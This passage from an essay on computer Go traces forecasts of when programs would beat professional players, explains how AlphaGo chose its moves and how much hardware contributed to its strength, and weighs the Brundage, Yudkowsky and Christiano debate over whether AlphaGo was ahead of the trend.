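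| Layers | 8 | 12 |
| Expert moves predicted | 44% | 55% |
| Wins against GNU Go, a traditional program | 86% | 97% |
| Wins against Fuego, an MCTS program | About 12% | 20% to 30%, against a newer version |

The 86% figure comes from the Chessprogramming wiki, and the results against Fuego come from Huang (2014), in the computer-go mailing list discussion *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 97% of games against an opponent is about 290 points stronger than one who wins 86% against the same opponent, or a little over one amateur rank.

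The abstract's claim that the network was as accurate as a 6 dan human was weaker than it sounded. Silver told the list that Huang had measured his own accuracy while tired from working on the paper, and asked whether others would test themselves on 200 positions. Predicting moves as accurately as a 6 dan also doesn't mean playing as well as one, since a single blunder in the 45% of moves the network failed to predict can lose the game. The researchers acknowledged that the network sometimes misjudged whether large groups would live or die.

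Several Go programmers on the list immediately saw the importance of the results. Stefan Kaitschick wrote, "Looks like the age of nn is here." Van der Werf found the results so impressive that they seemed "a bit suspicious", and wanted tests on professional games newer than the training data. Mark Wagner expected many on the list to try combining such networks with MCTS in the next few months. Hugh Perkins estimated that training on rented computers would cost $125 for Clark and Storkey's network and $2,025 for the larger one, which he thought was a lot for a weekend hobby but well within an organisation's means. The factors he listed actually multiply to about $1,340, not $2,025.

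Adding search to the network had so far brought a modest gain. A version that also simulated 10,000 games per move beat the network alone 67% of the time, a gain of about half a rank. Yamashita thought that seemed small. But MCTS was good at judging the large groups that confused the network. Maddison and his co-authors noted that both methods improved with more computing power and predicted "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible", but gave no date.

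AlphaGo would also need a network that could evaluate positions, and that was still missing. Detlef Schmicker pointed out that networks might do this well, but that training data were hard to get. Every expert game supplies hundreds of examples of the next move, but nobody had a comparable collection of positions with reliable scores. DeepMind later made its own by having its program play millions of games against itself and recording who won.

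There was also a hint that DeepMind was working on more than it had published. Martin Müller, one of Fuego's developers, noticed that the paper mentioned a strong Go program. When he asked for game records, Silver promised one game but said, "we only have approval to release the material in the paper".

Other networks followed in 2015. At Facebook, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu built Darkforest, which predicted moves with a neural network, and later added MCTS. By January 2016 their best version held 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. *2015 CGF Open* (Yamashita, 2015) described a new program called nlp, which always played its network's first choice. It placed third, apparently on the 9 by 9 board, at a tournament in Japan on October 3 and 4, just before AlphaGo's match with Fan began on October 5.

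These programs showed that neural networks could end the stall, but not how soon a program would beat a professional. Darkforest, at 5 dan, was still no stronger than Zen had been in 2012.

### Forecasts made in 2015

In February 2015 Hassabis told an audience in Cambridge that Go would be solved by about 2016. Charles Matthews, a British 3 dan who had taught Hassabis Go at university, reported this the next day in *Go and AI*, on the forum Life in 19x19. He wrote that DeepMind apparently had a program about as strong as he was, and that it didn't come from refining the usual methods.

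Most replies were sceptical. John Fairbairn couldn't tell what "solved" meant, since mathematicians use the word for knowing the best play from the start of a game. Robert Jasiek, who wrote books on Go theory, considered several meanings and said he would be "more than surprised" if a program surpassed the strongest human in 2016. Another member, palapiku, read the December paper and objected that most of the MCTS programs in its tests were well below full strength because they had simulated only 10,000 games per move. palapiku thought the paper might be a significant breakthrough, but added, "Probably not by 2016 though". In 2011 palapiku had guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away.

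The objections to the paper were fair, and a 3 dan program was weaker than Zen. But Hassabis knew how fast DeepMind's program was improving and how much effort the company would put into it. His forecast was partly a plan, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well an outsider could have done.

Michael Bowling was an outsider to Go, but his group at the University of Alberta had essentially solved a two-player form of poker. At a conference in early 2015, he predicted that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, reported that experts at a gathering in the field at about the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. Coulom's ten-year forecast had not accounted for such an effort. However, both accounts became public only after AlphaGo's victory, when people had more reason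 to recall optimistic remarks than pessimistic ones.

The forum poll from that summer is useful because members voted before they knew the result. On June 25, phillip1882 (2015) offered them four dates to choose from in *when do you think computers 9 dan?*. Voting closed on October 3, two days before AlphaGo's first game against Fan.

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 14% |
| 2025 | 8 | 38% |
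| 2030 | 6 | 29% |
| 2035 or later | 4 | 19% |

The median answer was 2025, but "9 dan" was ambiguous. One member replied that the answer depended on the server, and another suggested that a program ranked 6 dan on KGS might already be 9 dan on Tygem, an Asian server with easier ranks. For a professional 9 dan, the right answer was 2016, which wasn't among the options.

The voters were also a small, self-selected group, and those who posted ranged from a 15 kyu player to strong amateurs. Even in a random sample, 3 votes out of 21 would be compatible with a true share of about 3% to 36%. Six months after the neural network papers, most of these Go enthusiasts expected to wait another decade or more, but the poll can't show what researchers expected.

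Some answers in the discussion had little basis. hyperpape chose 2030 after being impressed by a program's win against Cho Chikun with a three-stone handicap. Someone pointed out that Crazy Stone had lost that game, and hyperpape admitted the mistake. Another member gave a range from 2030 to 2100, depending on whether there was a breakthrough soon.

Mike Novack declined to give a date: "Based on how go playing software has progressed, I would say 'unpredictable'." He argued that programs had improved in jumps when someone found a new method, and that MCTS was now near diminishing returns. He thought it was too early to tell what neural networks might add. He suggested that a network could propose a few moves for MCTS to choose between, and that training it on something besides expert moves might work better, both of which AlphaGo did. A forecaster with the same view could have given a wide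 range of dates that included 2016, but the poll accepted only one answer.

### How far off the forecasts were

Nobody had published a systematic survey of experts on the future of Go before AlphaGo beat Fan. The available forecasts come from remarks and forum posts by people whose expertise varied widely. Below, the errors in forecasts of when AI would beat a professional are measured against AlphaGo's win over Fan in October 2015, and those in forecasts of when it would surpass the best humans are measured against its win over Lee in March 2016.

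| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Yamashita | Superhuman play | 2015 | About 1 year too early |
| June 2011 | palapiku, forum member | Better-than-human play | Maybe 10 years | About 5 years too late |
| March 2012 | Laman, forum member | Beat a professional, even game | About 10 years | About 6½ years too late |
| March 2012 | yoyoma's poll, median | Hold 7 dan on KGS | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years too early |
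| March 2014, published in May | Coulom | Win without a handicap | Maybe 10 years | About 8 years too late, against either opponent |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Beat the world champion | About 10 years, if the trend continued | About 8 years too late |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and co-authors | Match the best humans | "Eventually" | No date to score |
| Early 2015 | Bowling | Superhuman play | At most 5 years | None: it happened within the limit |
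| February 2015 | Hassabis | Go "solved" | About 2016 | None, if "solved" means beating Lee |
| June to October 2015 | phillip1882's poll, median | "9 dan" | 2025 | About 9 years too late, if professional 9 dan |

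## AlphaGo's matches and the forecasts made between them, 2015 to 2017

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined MCTS with a policy network and a value network, which DeepMind trained in three stages:

1. The policy network, which had 13 layers, learned from people. DeepMind showed it 30 million positions from 160,000 recorded games, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, and adjusted it to give more probability to the move the player had chosen. It ended up predicting about 57% of moves, against 55% for the network Maddison and his colleagues had published in 2014.
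2. A copy of the policy network improved by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself.
3. DeepMind used these networks to generate 30 million games of self-play. It took one position from each game and trained the value network to predict the winner from it.

The third stage produced the collection of scored positions that Go programmers had lacked in 2014. Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone but have the same winner, so a network trained on many positions from one game can memorise the result instead of learning to judge the board. DeepMind therefore took only one position from each game. When Silver and colleagues first trained the network on human games, its average squared error on new positions was 0.37. With the self-play games, the error was 0.234.

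During a match, AlphaGo searched a tree of moves as earlier MCTS programs did, but the policy network guided the search. In each round, the program followed the moves with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that began with the move, and *P* is the probability the policy network gives it. As in UCT, *n* counts the move's trials, *N* counts all simulations from the position, and *c* is a constant. After 900 simulations, an untried move with a probability of 40% gets a bonus of 12*c*, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.03*c*. The search therefore rarely tries moves to which the network gives a low probability. The bonus also shrinks quickly as a move is tried. After 99 trials, the 40% move's bonus would be only about 0.12*c*, so if the move keeps losing, the program soon switches to others.

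When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two estimates of who would win, one from the value network and one from a quick simulated game played to the end, as in older programs. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often. Because it maximised the chance of winning and ignored the margin, it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 85% chance of a large one.

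DeepMind also tested single-machine versions with one part missing. Darren Cook, who had lost the bet with John Tromp, listed the results on the computer-go mailing list. Removing the policy network lowered the program's rating by 813 Elo points, removing the simulated games lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. A version with any two of the three was stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Programmers had thought the value network would be the hardest part to build, but the policy network and simulated games would have been enough to end the stall in computer Go without it.

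Little in AlphaGo's design was new. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, said the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined the components. Petr Baudis, who wrote the Go program Pachi, told the mailing list he was "a bit disappointed" that AlphaGo hadn't required new kinds of machine learning model. He thought computing power explained much of the success, but he didn't think this made the achievement easy, because anyone who had tried to run MCTS on many linked computers knew that extra hardware often added little strength. He thought AlphaGo's method made much better use of computing power during training than earlier methods had.

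### The match with Fan Hui

Fan Hui, the European champion, played AlphaGo in London in October 2015. "Before I played with AlphaGo, I thought I would win," he said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Toby Manning, the referee, also expected Fan to win. Fan lost all five formal games, in which each side had an hour plus three 30-second overtime periods.

After each formal game, Fan and AlphaGo played an informal one with only the overtime periods, and Fan won two of these five. Hideki Kato, who worked on the Go program Zen, thought AlphaGo took about 30 seconds a move under either time limit. If so, only Fan was playing under worse conditions in the informal games. Kato wondered why DeepMind hadn't published them, since he thought the ones AlphaGo lost would reveal the most about it.

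A 5–0 score is weak evidence of how strong the winner is. A player with a 55% chance in each game would win all five about 5% of the time, and, as one member of the list pointed out, a clean sweep sets no upper limit on the winner's strength. Counting the informal games makes the score 8–2, which implies a lead of about 240 Elo points. A rough conversion from professional ranks put Fan about 540 points below Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo would have been about 300 points below Lee. At that gap, it would win 15% of games and about 3% of five-game matches.

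DeepMind kept the result private until January 27, 2016, when it published its paper and announced the match with Lee. It also reported that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. David Fotland, who wrote the Go program Many Faces of Go, called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". On the mailing list he ranked it with the invention of MCTS. Ingo Althöfer recalled advising a colleague a year earlier not to make neural networks a central topic of a research proposal, and described this as the worst failure of intuition in his mathematical life so far.

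Conn (2016) reported in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* that Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, said the field "did not expect this to happen so soon". In the same article, Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said many experts had not expected it in the next decade. Manning thought Go players had been expecting to wait "another 10 years or so".

None of them named a forecaster. Their impressions fit Coulom's guess and the forum polls, but may partly reflect Coulom's widely repeated interview, so they add little independent evidence. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo beat a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible". He had told the audience in Cambridge in 2015 to expect it by about 2016.

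### Seven weeks of forecasts

Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day. Like everyone outside DeepMind, he could judge AlphaGo only by its five formal games against Fan.

Myungwan Kim, the professional who had given MoGo a nine-stone handicap and lost in 2008, spent two hours analysing those games on video. He thought AlphaGo had made a mistake early in the first game and trailed for most of it. He concluded that the program that played Fan would have no chance against Lee, according to a summary quoted in *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, a thread on a computer chess forum. Kim said that professionals who had studied the games generally agreed it would need a handicap of one or two stones. The forum member who quoted him guessed that a stone was worth about 300 Elo points at that level, which would mean AlphaGo won between 3% and 15% of even games against Lee.

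Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion, reportedly gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance against Lee. Cook found this in a reader's comment on a Go blog, so the wording is second-hand. The estimate is close to the 3% chance of winning a match that follows from the 8–2 score, so the professionals seem to have judged the October program's strength accurately.

Kim and Ke were also more careful than people often remember, and neither statement was a forecast for the March match. Kim was talking about AlphaGo "as it played against Fan Hui", and Ke reportedly added that it could get stronger and that nobody knew its future.

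The computer scientists who forecast the March match were no more optimistic about AlphaGo's chances than the Go players were. Fotland expected Lee to win but to be shocked at how strong the program was. Jonathan Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee because AlphaGo was like a child prodigy that had learned quickly but lacked experience. He noted that Deep Blue had started regularly beating chess grandmasters in 1989 and took another eight years to beat Kasparov. He expected the remaining progress to be much faster in Go, and thought a program could beat the top humans "within a year or two".

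Baudis bet on Lee for a more technical reason. Programs that used MCTS were bad at long capturing races, in which two surrounded groups each try to capture the other first, and he saw nothing in AlphaGo's design that fixed this. He thought the networks mostly compensated with good intuition and a memory for common shapes. He expected AlphaGo to "collapse just as current programs would" if Lee could steer the game into a confusing fight.

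Aja Huang of DeepMind replied that AlphaGo had won nearly all its games against Crazy Stone and Zen, and still did well when it gave them four handicap stones. On computer-go.info's scale, a program that wins half its games against Crazy Stone while giving it four stones is 3½ ranks stronger, which would put AlphaGo level with a 9-dan professional. But Baudis pointed out that the other programs were bad at the same kinds of fight as AlphaGo, so they wouldn't expose its mistakes.

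Huang wasn't allowed to say how strong AlphaGo had become since October, so outsiders had to guess from the company's behaviour. Daniel Shawul, a member of the chess forum, noticed that three members of the team had said they were "quietly confident", and inferred that they had something new. Jesse Gersenson argued in the same thread that a professional could judge how the old version played, but that its developers could better judge how fast it was improving.

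The French researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud made the same distinction just before the match. In *Human vs Machine*, published in CNRS News, they wrote that DeepMind's own engineers agreed the October version would have lost to Lee. The engineers said the current version was much stronger, and only they could test it. Cauwet and Teytaud concluded that DeepMind's optimism "could thus prove reliable". Teytaud had worked on the Go program MoGo, so he knew how little one can learn from old games about a program still in development.

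When Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, first heard of DeepMind's challenge to Lee Sedol, she thought the company must have no idea how strong he was. After learning more about AlphaGo, she gave each side a 50% chance of winning.

Forecasters also had good reasons to discount DeepMind's confidence. Companies rarely predict their own defeat in a public match they have announced, and IBM had lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996. David Silver did not predict a win and said only that the team would be "very disappointed" to lose.

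### The Metaculus forecast

The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users whether an AI player would beat a professionally ranked human at Go in 2016. The question was open from December 22, 2015, to March 1, 2016. According to Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), 131 people took part and the final forecast was 90%.

That number is not good evidence of foresight, because by the time the question closed, it was public knowledge that AlphaGo had beaten one professional and would soon play another. The question also covered a win over any professional, which was easier to predict than a win over Lee.

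The community's score for the whole period roughly indicates what users thought before the announcement. Metaculus gives a forecast of probability *p* a baseline score of 100 × (log<sub>2</sub> *p* + 1) if the event happens, and averages the score over the time the question is open. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0, and a constant 90% would have scored 85. The community scored −4.4, so its forecast must have been below 50% for a lot of that time.

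The question was open for 36 days before the announcement and 34 days after it. If the forecast jumped to 90% immediately after the announcement and stayed there, the earlier forecasts must have averaged −89 points for the overall score to be −4.4. A constant forecast of about 27% would have scored −89. If the later forecasts were instead equivalent to a constant 75%, the earlier ones were equivalent to a constant forecast of about 32%.

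So these forecasters probably gave a win over a professional in 2016 about a 30% chance, two months after AlphaGo had secretly beaten Fan. This estimate is reconstructed from a single number, but it suggests they were much less pessimistic than the forum voters of mid-2015, most of whom had chosen 2025 or later for a harder or at least vaguer milestone.

### AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol

AlphaGo and Lee played in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis wrote that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game.

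| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | He would win 5–0 or 4–1 | He lost 1–4 |
| Fotland | Lee would win, but be shocked | Wrong about the winner |
| Schaeffer | Lee would win in March | Wrong |
| Schaeffer | A program could beat the best within a year or two | It took seven weeks |
| Baudis | Lee would win | Wrong |
| Hajin Lee | 50% for each side | AlphaGo won |
| Kim | The October version would need one or two stones | Never tested |
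| Ke Jie | The October version had less than a 5% chance | Never tested |
| Cauwet and Teytaud | DeepMind's optimism could prove reliable | It did |

Those who picked Lee went wrong mostly because they judged the March program by how it had played in October, though AlphaGo had kept improving in the five months between. If it was about 300 rating points below Lee in October and, as its 4–1 win suggests, about 240 above him in March, it gained about 540 points, or more than two amateur ranks. At the pace of the best public programs since 2011, gaining two ranks would have taken about seven years. Five games are too few to measure the gap precisely, though, since an equal player would win at least four of them 19% of the time.

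An outsider might have foreseen that AlphaGo would reach Lee's level by extrapolating from its earlier progress. Charles Matthews had reported in February 2015 that DeepMind's program seemed about as strong as he was, at amateur 3 dan. Eight months later it beat Fan, whose 2-dan professional rank corresponds to amateur 6⅔ dan. It had therefore gained at least 3⅔ ranks, or almost half a rank a month. Five more months at the same rate would have added about 2⅓ ranks and brought the program to 9 dan, level with Lee.

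This extrapolation supports something like Hajin Lee's 50%, and it uses information that was public before the match. It doesn't justify confidence in AlphaGo, because it uses only two points, one of them a second-hand remark, and programs often improve more slowly as they get stronger.

Baudis's technical argument held up better than his bet. Lee won the fourth game after he played an unexpected move in a complicated fight in the centre and AlphaGo replied badly. Baudis had also expected strong players to "learn to beat it" if they could play it often enough, as amateurs did with weaker programs. Lee had only five games, but the later attacks on KataGo bore out the general point.

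### Ke Jie and the versions of 2017

During the match in Seoul, Ke Jie wrote that AlphaGo might beat Lee but could not beat Ke himself. Ke had a better claim than Lee to be the world's strongest player, so AlphaGo's win in Seoul left some doubt about whether it could beat the best human. In the winter of 2016–17, a new version of AlphaGo played 60 fast games online against leading professionals, including Ke, and won them all. In May 2017, Ke played it in a formal match in China and lost 0–3.

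Later that year DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had written in Scientific American during the Seoul match that DeepMind was probably already considering such a program. He also suggested that DeepMind might build versions that learned chess, which it did before the end of 2017 with AlphaZero.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

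By 2026 the question was how large a handicap the best human needs. In July, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Efimenko, 2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms, so the organisers chose conditions meant to give each side a roughly equal chance.

Shin had five hours per game, plus overtime of 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. That report valued Shin's two handicap stones at about 17 points. Another Chinese report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), put his starting lead at 18½ points.

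| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 17 | KataGo wins; Shin resigns after 245 moves |
| July 19 | Shin wins by 4½ points |
| July 21 | Shin wins by 11½ points |

According to 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, most people in the Go world thought before the match that a single win would be a success for Shin. Forecasters therefore underestimated the winning side again. Shin had aimed to win all three games, but after losing the first he thought even one win would be hard.

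Some later coverage made the result sound like a reversal of 2016. PC Gamer's headline, "Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine", left out the handicap. The scores suggest that Shin would have struggled without it. If he started 18½ points ahead, KataGo recovered 14 of those points in the second game and 7 in the third. These figures probably overstate how many points he would have lost in an even game, because a player with a large lead can give up points to avoid risky fights, and Shin did avoid them.

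One guess in 2015 was that a perfect player might be three stones stronger than a top professional. Shin's match against KataGo is consistent with that. A two-stone handicap is worth about 1½ ranks on the scale used for earlier programs, so KataGo at 20 seconds a move seems to be roughly 1½ ranks stronger than Shin with five hours. A perfect player would have to be stronger still, since KataGo makes mistakes and plays better with more time.

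Three games are too few to show whether the gap between Shin and KataGo is slightly more or less than two stones. If a two-stone handicap made them even, Shin would win at least two of three games half the time. KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against professionals, so most professionals probably need a larger handicap than Shin does. After the last game, Shin said he would like to try again on less favourable terms, as 이데일리 reported in *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

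## Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

On January 27, 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and took the result as a sign that such AI might arrive sooner than people thought. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that the jump was smaller than it looked, because AlphaGo had far more hardware, data and people behind it than earlier programs.

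Yudkowsky attributed the figure of a decade to DeepMind's paper, in which Silver and colleagues wrote only that people had believed a win over a professional "to be at least a decade away". Such forecasts can be ten years off even when progress stays on trend, so to show that AlphaGo broke the trend, one has to compare it with how fast earlier programs had been improving.

### Brundage's adjustments

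By Brundage's count, 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. Individuals or pairs had written the earlier programs Zen, Crazy Stone, Many Faces of Go and Aya, and university groups had written MoGo and Fuego (Grace 2013, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*). Brundage thought people should expect progress when so many strong researchers work on one problem. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result in Go with the program it had already built for Atari video games, without designing anything new.

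He also pointed out that AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, and that nobody knew how well it would play without them. DeepMind answered that question in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and became stronger than every earlier version. The human games may still have helped DeepMind reach professional level sooner, but the method didn't depend on them.

Brundage's third complaint was that DeepMind's chart of program strength left out the newest rivals. It showed Zen at 6 dan, though an experimental version had by then briefly reached 7 dan. Counting that version would make AlphaGo's lead over the next-best program about one rank smaller.

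His main argument was that AlphaGo's strength depended on hardware. With the same method, its rating ranged from about 2,200 Elo in its weakest configuration to over 3,000 in its strongest.

### What more hardware added

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo in 14 configurations, allowing it two seconds a move. The program ran several simulations at once, each in its own "search thread". Ordinary processors (CPUs) played out the simulated games, while graphics processors (GPUs), which suit the arithmetic in neural networks, ran the policy and value networks.

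The last column below shows the average gain in rating per doubling. For the versions that ran on many machines, this means doublings of GPUs, though the CPUs and threads grew by similar factors.

| What increased | Threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 | |
| | 2 | 48 | 8 | 2,393 | 190 |
| | 4 | 48 | 8 | 2,564 | 171 |
| | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 | 101 |
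| | 16 | 48 | 8 | 2,778 | 113 |
| | 32 | 48 | 8 | 2,867 | 89 |
| | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 71 |
| GPUs | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | |
| | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 112 |
| | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 40 |
| Whole system | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | |
| | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 176 |
| | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 94 |
| | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 42 |

Each kind of hardware helped less as DeepMind added more of it. If gains continued at the rate of the last increase, doubling the whole system would add 42 Elo points, enough to win 56% of games against the smaller version. The largest gain came from adding a second GPU, probably because one GPU had to run both networks and couldn't keep up with the search.

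Brundage was right that hardware alone changed AlphaGo's rating by nearly 1,000 points, or more than four amateur ranks. But few people would choose the weakest configurations for a match. One used a single search thread on a machine with 48 CPUs, which presumably left most of the machine idle. The hardware that only a large company was likely to provide mattered less. The largest system used 35 times as many GPUs as the full single machine and was rated 278 points higher, a gain of about 54 points per doubling of GPUs.

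Brundage also drew a conclusion from the table that supports part of Yudkowsky's view. If more hardware can take the same program from amateur to professional strength, the range of human ability must be fairly narrow. A team that first tried the method 10 or 20 years later, with much better computers, might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one step. Smooth progress in hardware could therefore produce a sudden result if nobody had tried the method earlier.

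### How much of the gap hardware explains

DeepMind rated Crazy Stone, the strongest rival it tested, at 1,929. It rated AlphaGo 1,211 points higher when the program ran on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and 961 points higher when it ran on one. By this measure, using many machines accounts for 250 points, about a fifth of the gap.

That may understate the role of hardware, because AlphaGo's single machine was better equipped too. DeepMind ran each rival in the best configuration it supported, which for Crazy Stone meant 32 CPUs and no GPUs. But even with a single GPU, AlphaGo was 252 Elo points ahead of Crazy Stone, which implies it would win about 81% of their games. AlphaGo also had less time in that test, with two seconds a move, while Crazy Stone had five in its own test.

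Without its two networks, AlphaGo was rated 1,457 on 48 CPUs, about 470 points below Crazy Stone. With both networks and the GPUs to run them, it was 961 points above Crazy Stone on the same number of CPUs. We can't separate the networks' contribution to this 1,433-point gain from that of the GPUs, because the networks needed far more computation than older methods of judging moves, and older programs had no use for GPUs.

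Brundage overstated what the networks could do alone. He wrote that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without tree search, but Silver and colleagues rated the policy network by itself at 1,517, and it won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone.

A fairer test would be to give Crazy Stone or Zen a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, as Brundage suggested. The result can be roughly estimated from measurements of how Go programs improve with more computing power. Grace collected tests in which a program gained around 100 Elo points each time its computing power doubled, with smaller gains at higher levels. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go, or about 74 per doubling.

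Going from 32 to 1,202 CPUs is 5.2 doublings, so Crazy Stone might have gained between 390 and 520 points. AlphaGo would still have been about 690 to 820 points ahead, or at least three ranks. This estimate may overstate Crazy Stone's gain from the extra CPUs, since Grace also reports that the Go program Pachi gained less from computers linked in a cluster than from a single machine. However, it doesn't credit Crazy Stone with any hardware to match AlphaGo's 176 GPUs.

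Closing the whole gap with hardware alone would have taken about 4,400 times Crazy Stone's computing power if each doubling added 100 points, and about 84,000 times at the rate Thompson and colleagues found. They also concluded that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Such figures can overstate the role of hardware, because programmers were improving their algorithms during the same years that computers were getting faster.

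The hardware AlphaGo played on therefore accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of its lead over Crazy Stone, and the networks for most of the rest. But DeepMind also needed hardware to train the networks. It used 50 GPUs for about a month: three weeks to learn from human moves, one day of reinforcement learning and one week to train the value network. That is about 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the computation needed to play the 30 million training games. People who wrote Go programs alone or in pairs would have struggled to pay for this, so Brundage's point about resources holds better for training than for play.

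Comparisons in other games have the same problem. In *Blog Posts*, Brundage checked his 2017 Atari forecasts in January 2018. He had predicted that the best program's median score would be between 300% and 500% of a human tester's. Ape-X reached 434%, but it used much more computing power than earlier programs. The best result he knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs Brundage consulted, said that comparing Ape-X with earlier methods was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers".

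### Dates from the earlier trend

Grace's study appeared in December 2013, so AlphaGo couldn't have influenced how she measured progress. She found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Zen had gained close to one dan a year since it began playing on KGS.

Some of her data showed uneven progress. In the Ing challenge matches against trainee professionals, the smallest handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't change over another three years. David Fotland also warned that estimates of programs' strength from before they played on KGS were poor, because few programs had entered tournaments with people.

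The simplest extrapolation starts from Zen's 6 dan rank and adds one rank a year until a program reaches amateur 9 dan, roughly level with the best professionals. That gives March 2015 if we count from March 2012, when Zen reached 6 dan, or December 2016 if we count from the publication of Grace's study, when no program had yet reached 7 dan. AlphaGo beat Lee between those dates, in March 2016, so it was almost exactly on trend.

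That neat result depends on using the average for three decades. A forecaster who measured the rate from KGS ranks would have got very different dates depending on the years chosen:

| From | To | Ranks gained per year | Date for 9 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007, 2 to 3 kyu | March 2012, 6 dan | 1.7 | Late 2013 |
| August 2010, 3 dan | March 2012, 6 dan | 1.9 | Late 2013 |
| October 2007, 2 to 3 kyu | Early 2015, 6 dan | 1.0 | Early 2018 |
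| August 2010, 3 dan | Early 2015, 6 dan | 0.7 | 2019 |
| June 2011, 5 dan | Early 2015, 6 dan | 0.3 | 2026 |

Depending on the row, AlphaGo was anywhere from more than two years late to ten years early. Yudkowsky's figure of a decade matches only the last row, which covers little more than the period when progress had stalled. Someone who measured the trend only up to 2012 would have concluded by 2016 that computer Go was behind schedule.

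Whole-number ranks add more uncertainty. When Zen first held 3 dan, a forum member in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010) noted that KGS placed it halfway between 3 and 4 dan. Starting from 3½ dan instead of 3 moves the fourth date from 2019 to 2020.

The third row is probably the fairest of the five. It covers the longest period, includes both the rapid improvement after MCTS and the stall that followed, and gives the same rate as Grace's three decades of data. It suggests that AlphaGo reached Lee's level about two years earlier than the trend predicted.

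### Stones or Elo points

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, made a similar calculation in a discussion with Yudkowsky in 2021. He started from programs at 4 to 5 dan in 2012 and a trend of one stone a year. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that played Fan was 4 or 5 stones stronger than those programs, by DeepMind's ratings. Christiano attributed one of those stones to the extra computing power it used during games. He concluded that reaching the level of the best humans had not been a big departure from the trend.

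Christiano was more impressed by AlphaGo Zero, which gained about another eight stones by late 2017, putting it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. After subtracting three stones for computing power, he estimated that it was about six years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring in stones because a small difference in handicap between top professionals might mean a large difference in how often one beats the other, which is what Elo ratings measure. He worried that someone could search past data for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he used predated AlphaGo, and that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, about 230.

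Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo points. He put the trend at about 200 points a year and AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and noted that games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. His first revised estimate was 7 to 9 years, and his final guess was about 10. Yudkowsky had claimed a decade for the much weaker program that beat Fan, so Christiano's guess supports a lead of that size for AlphaGo Zero but not for the earlier program.

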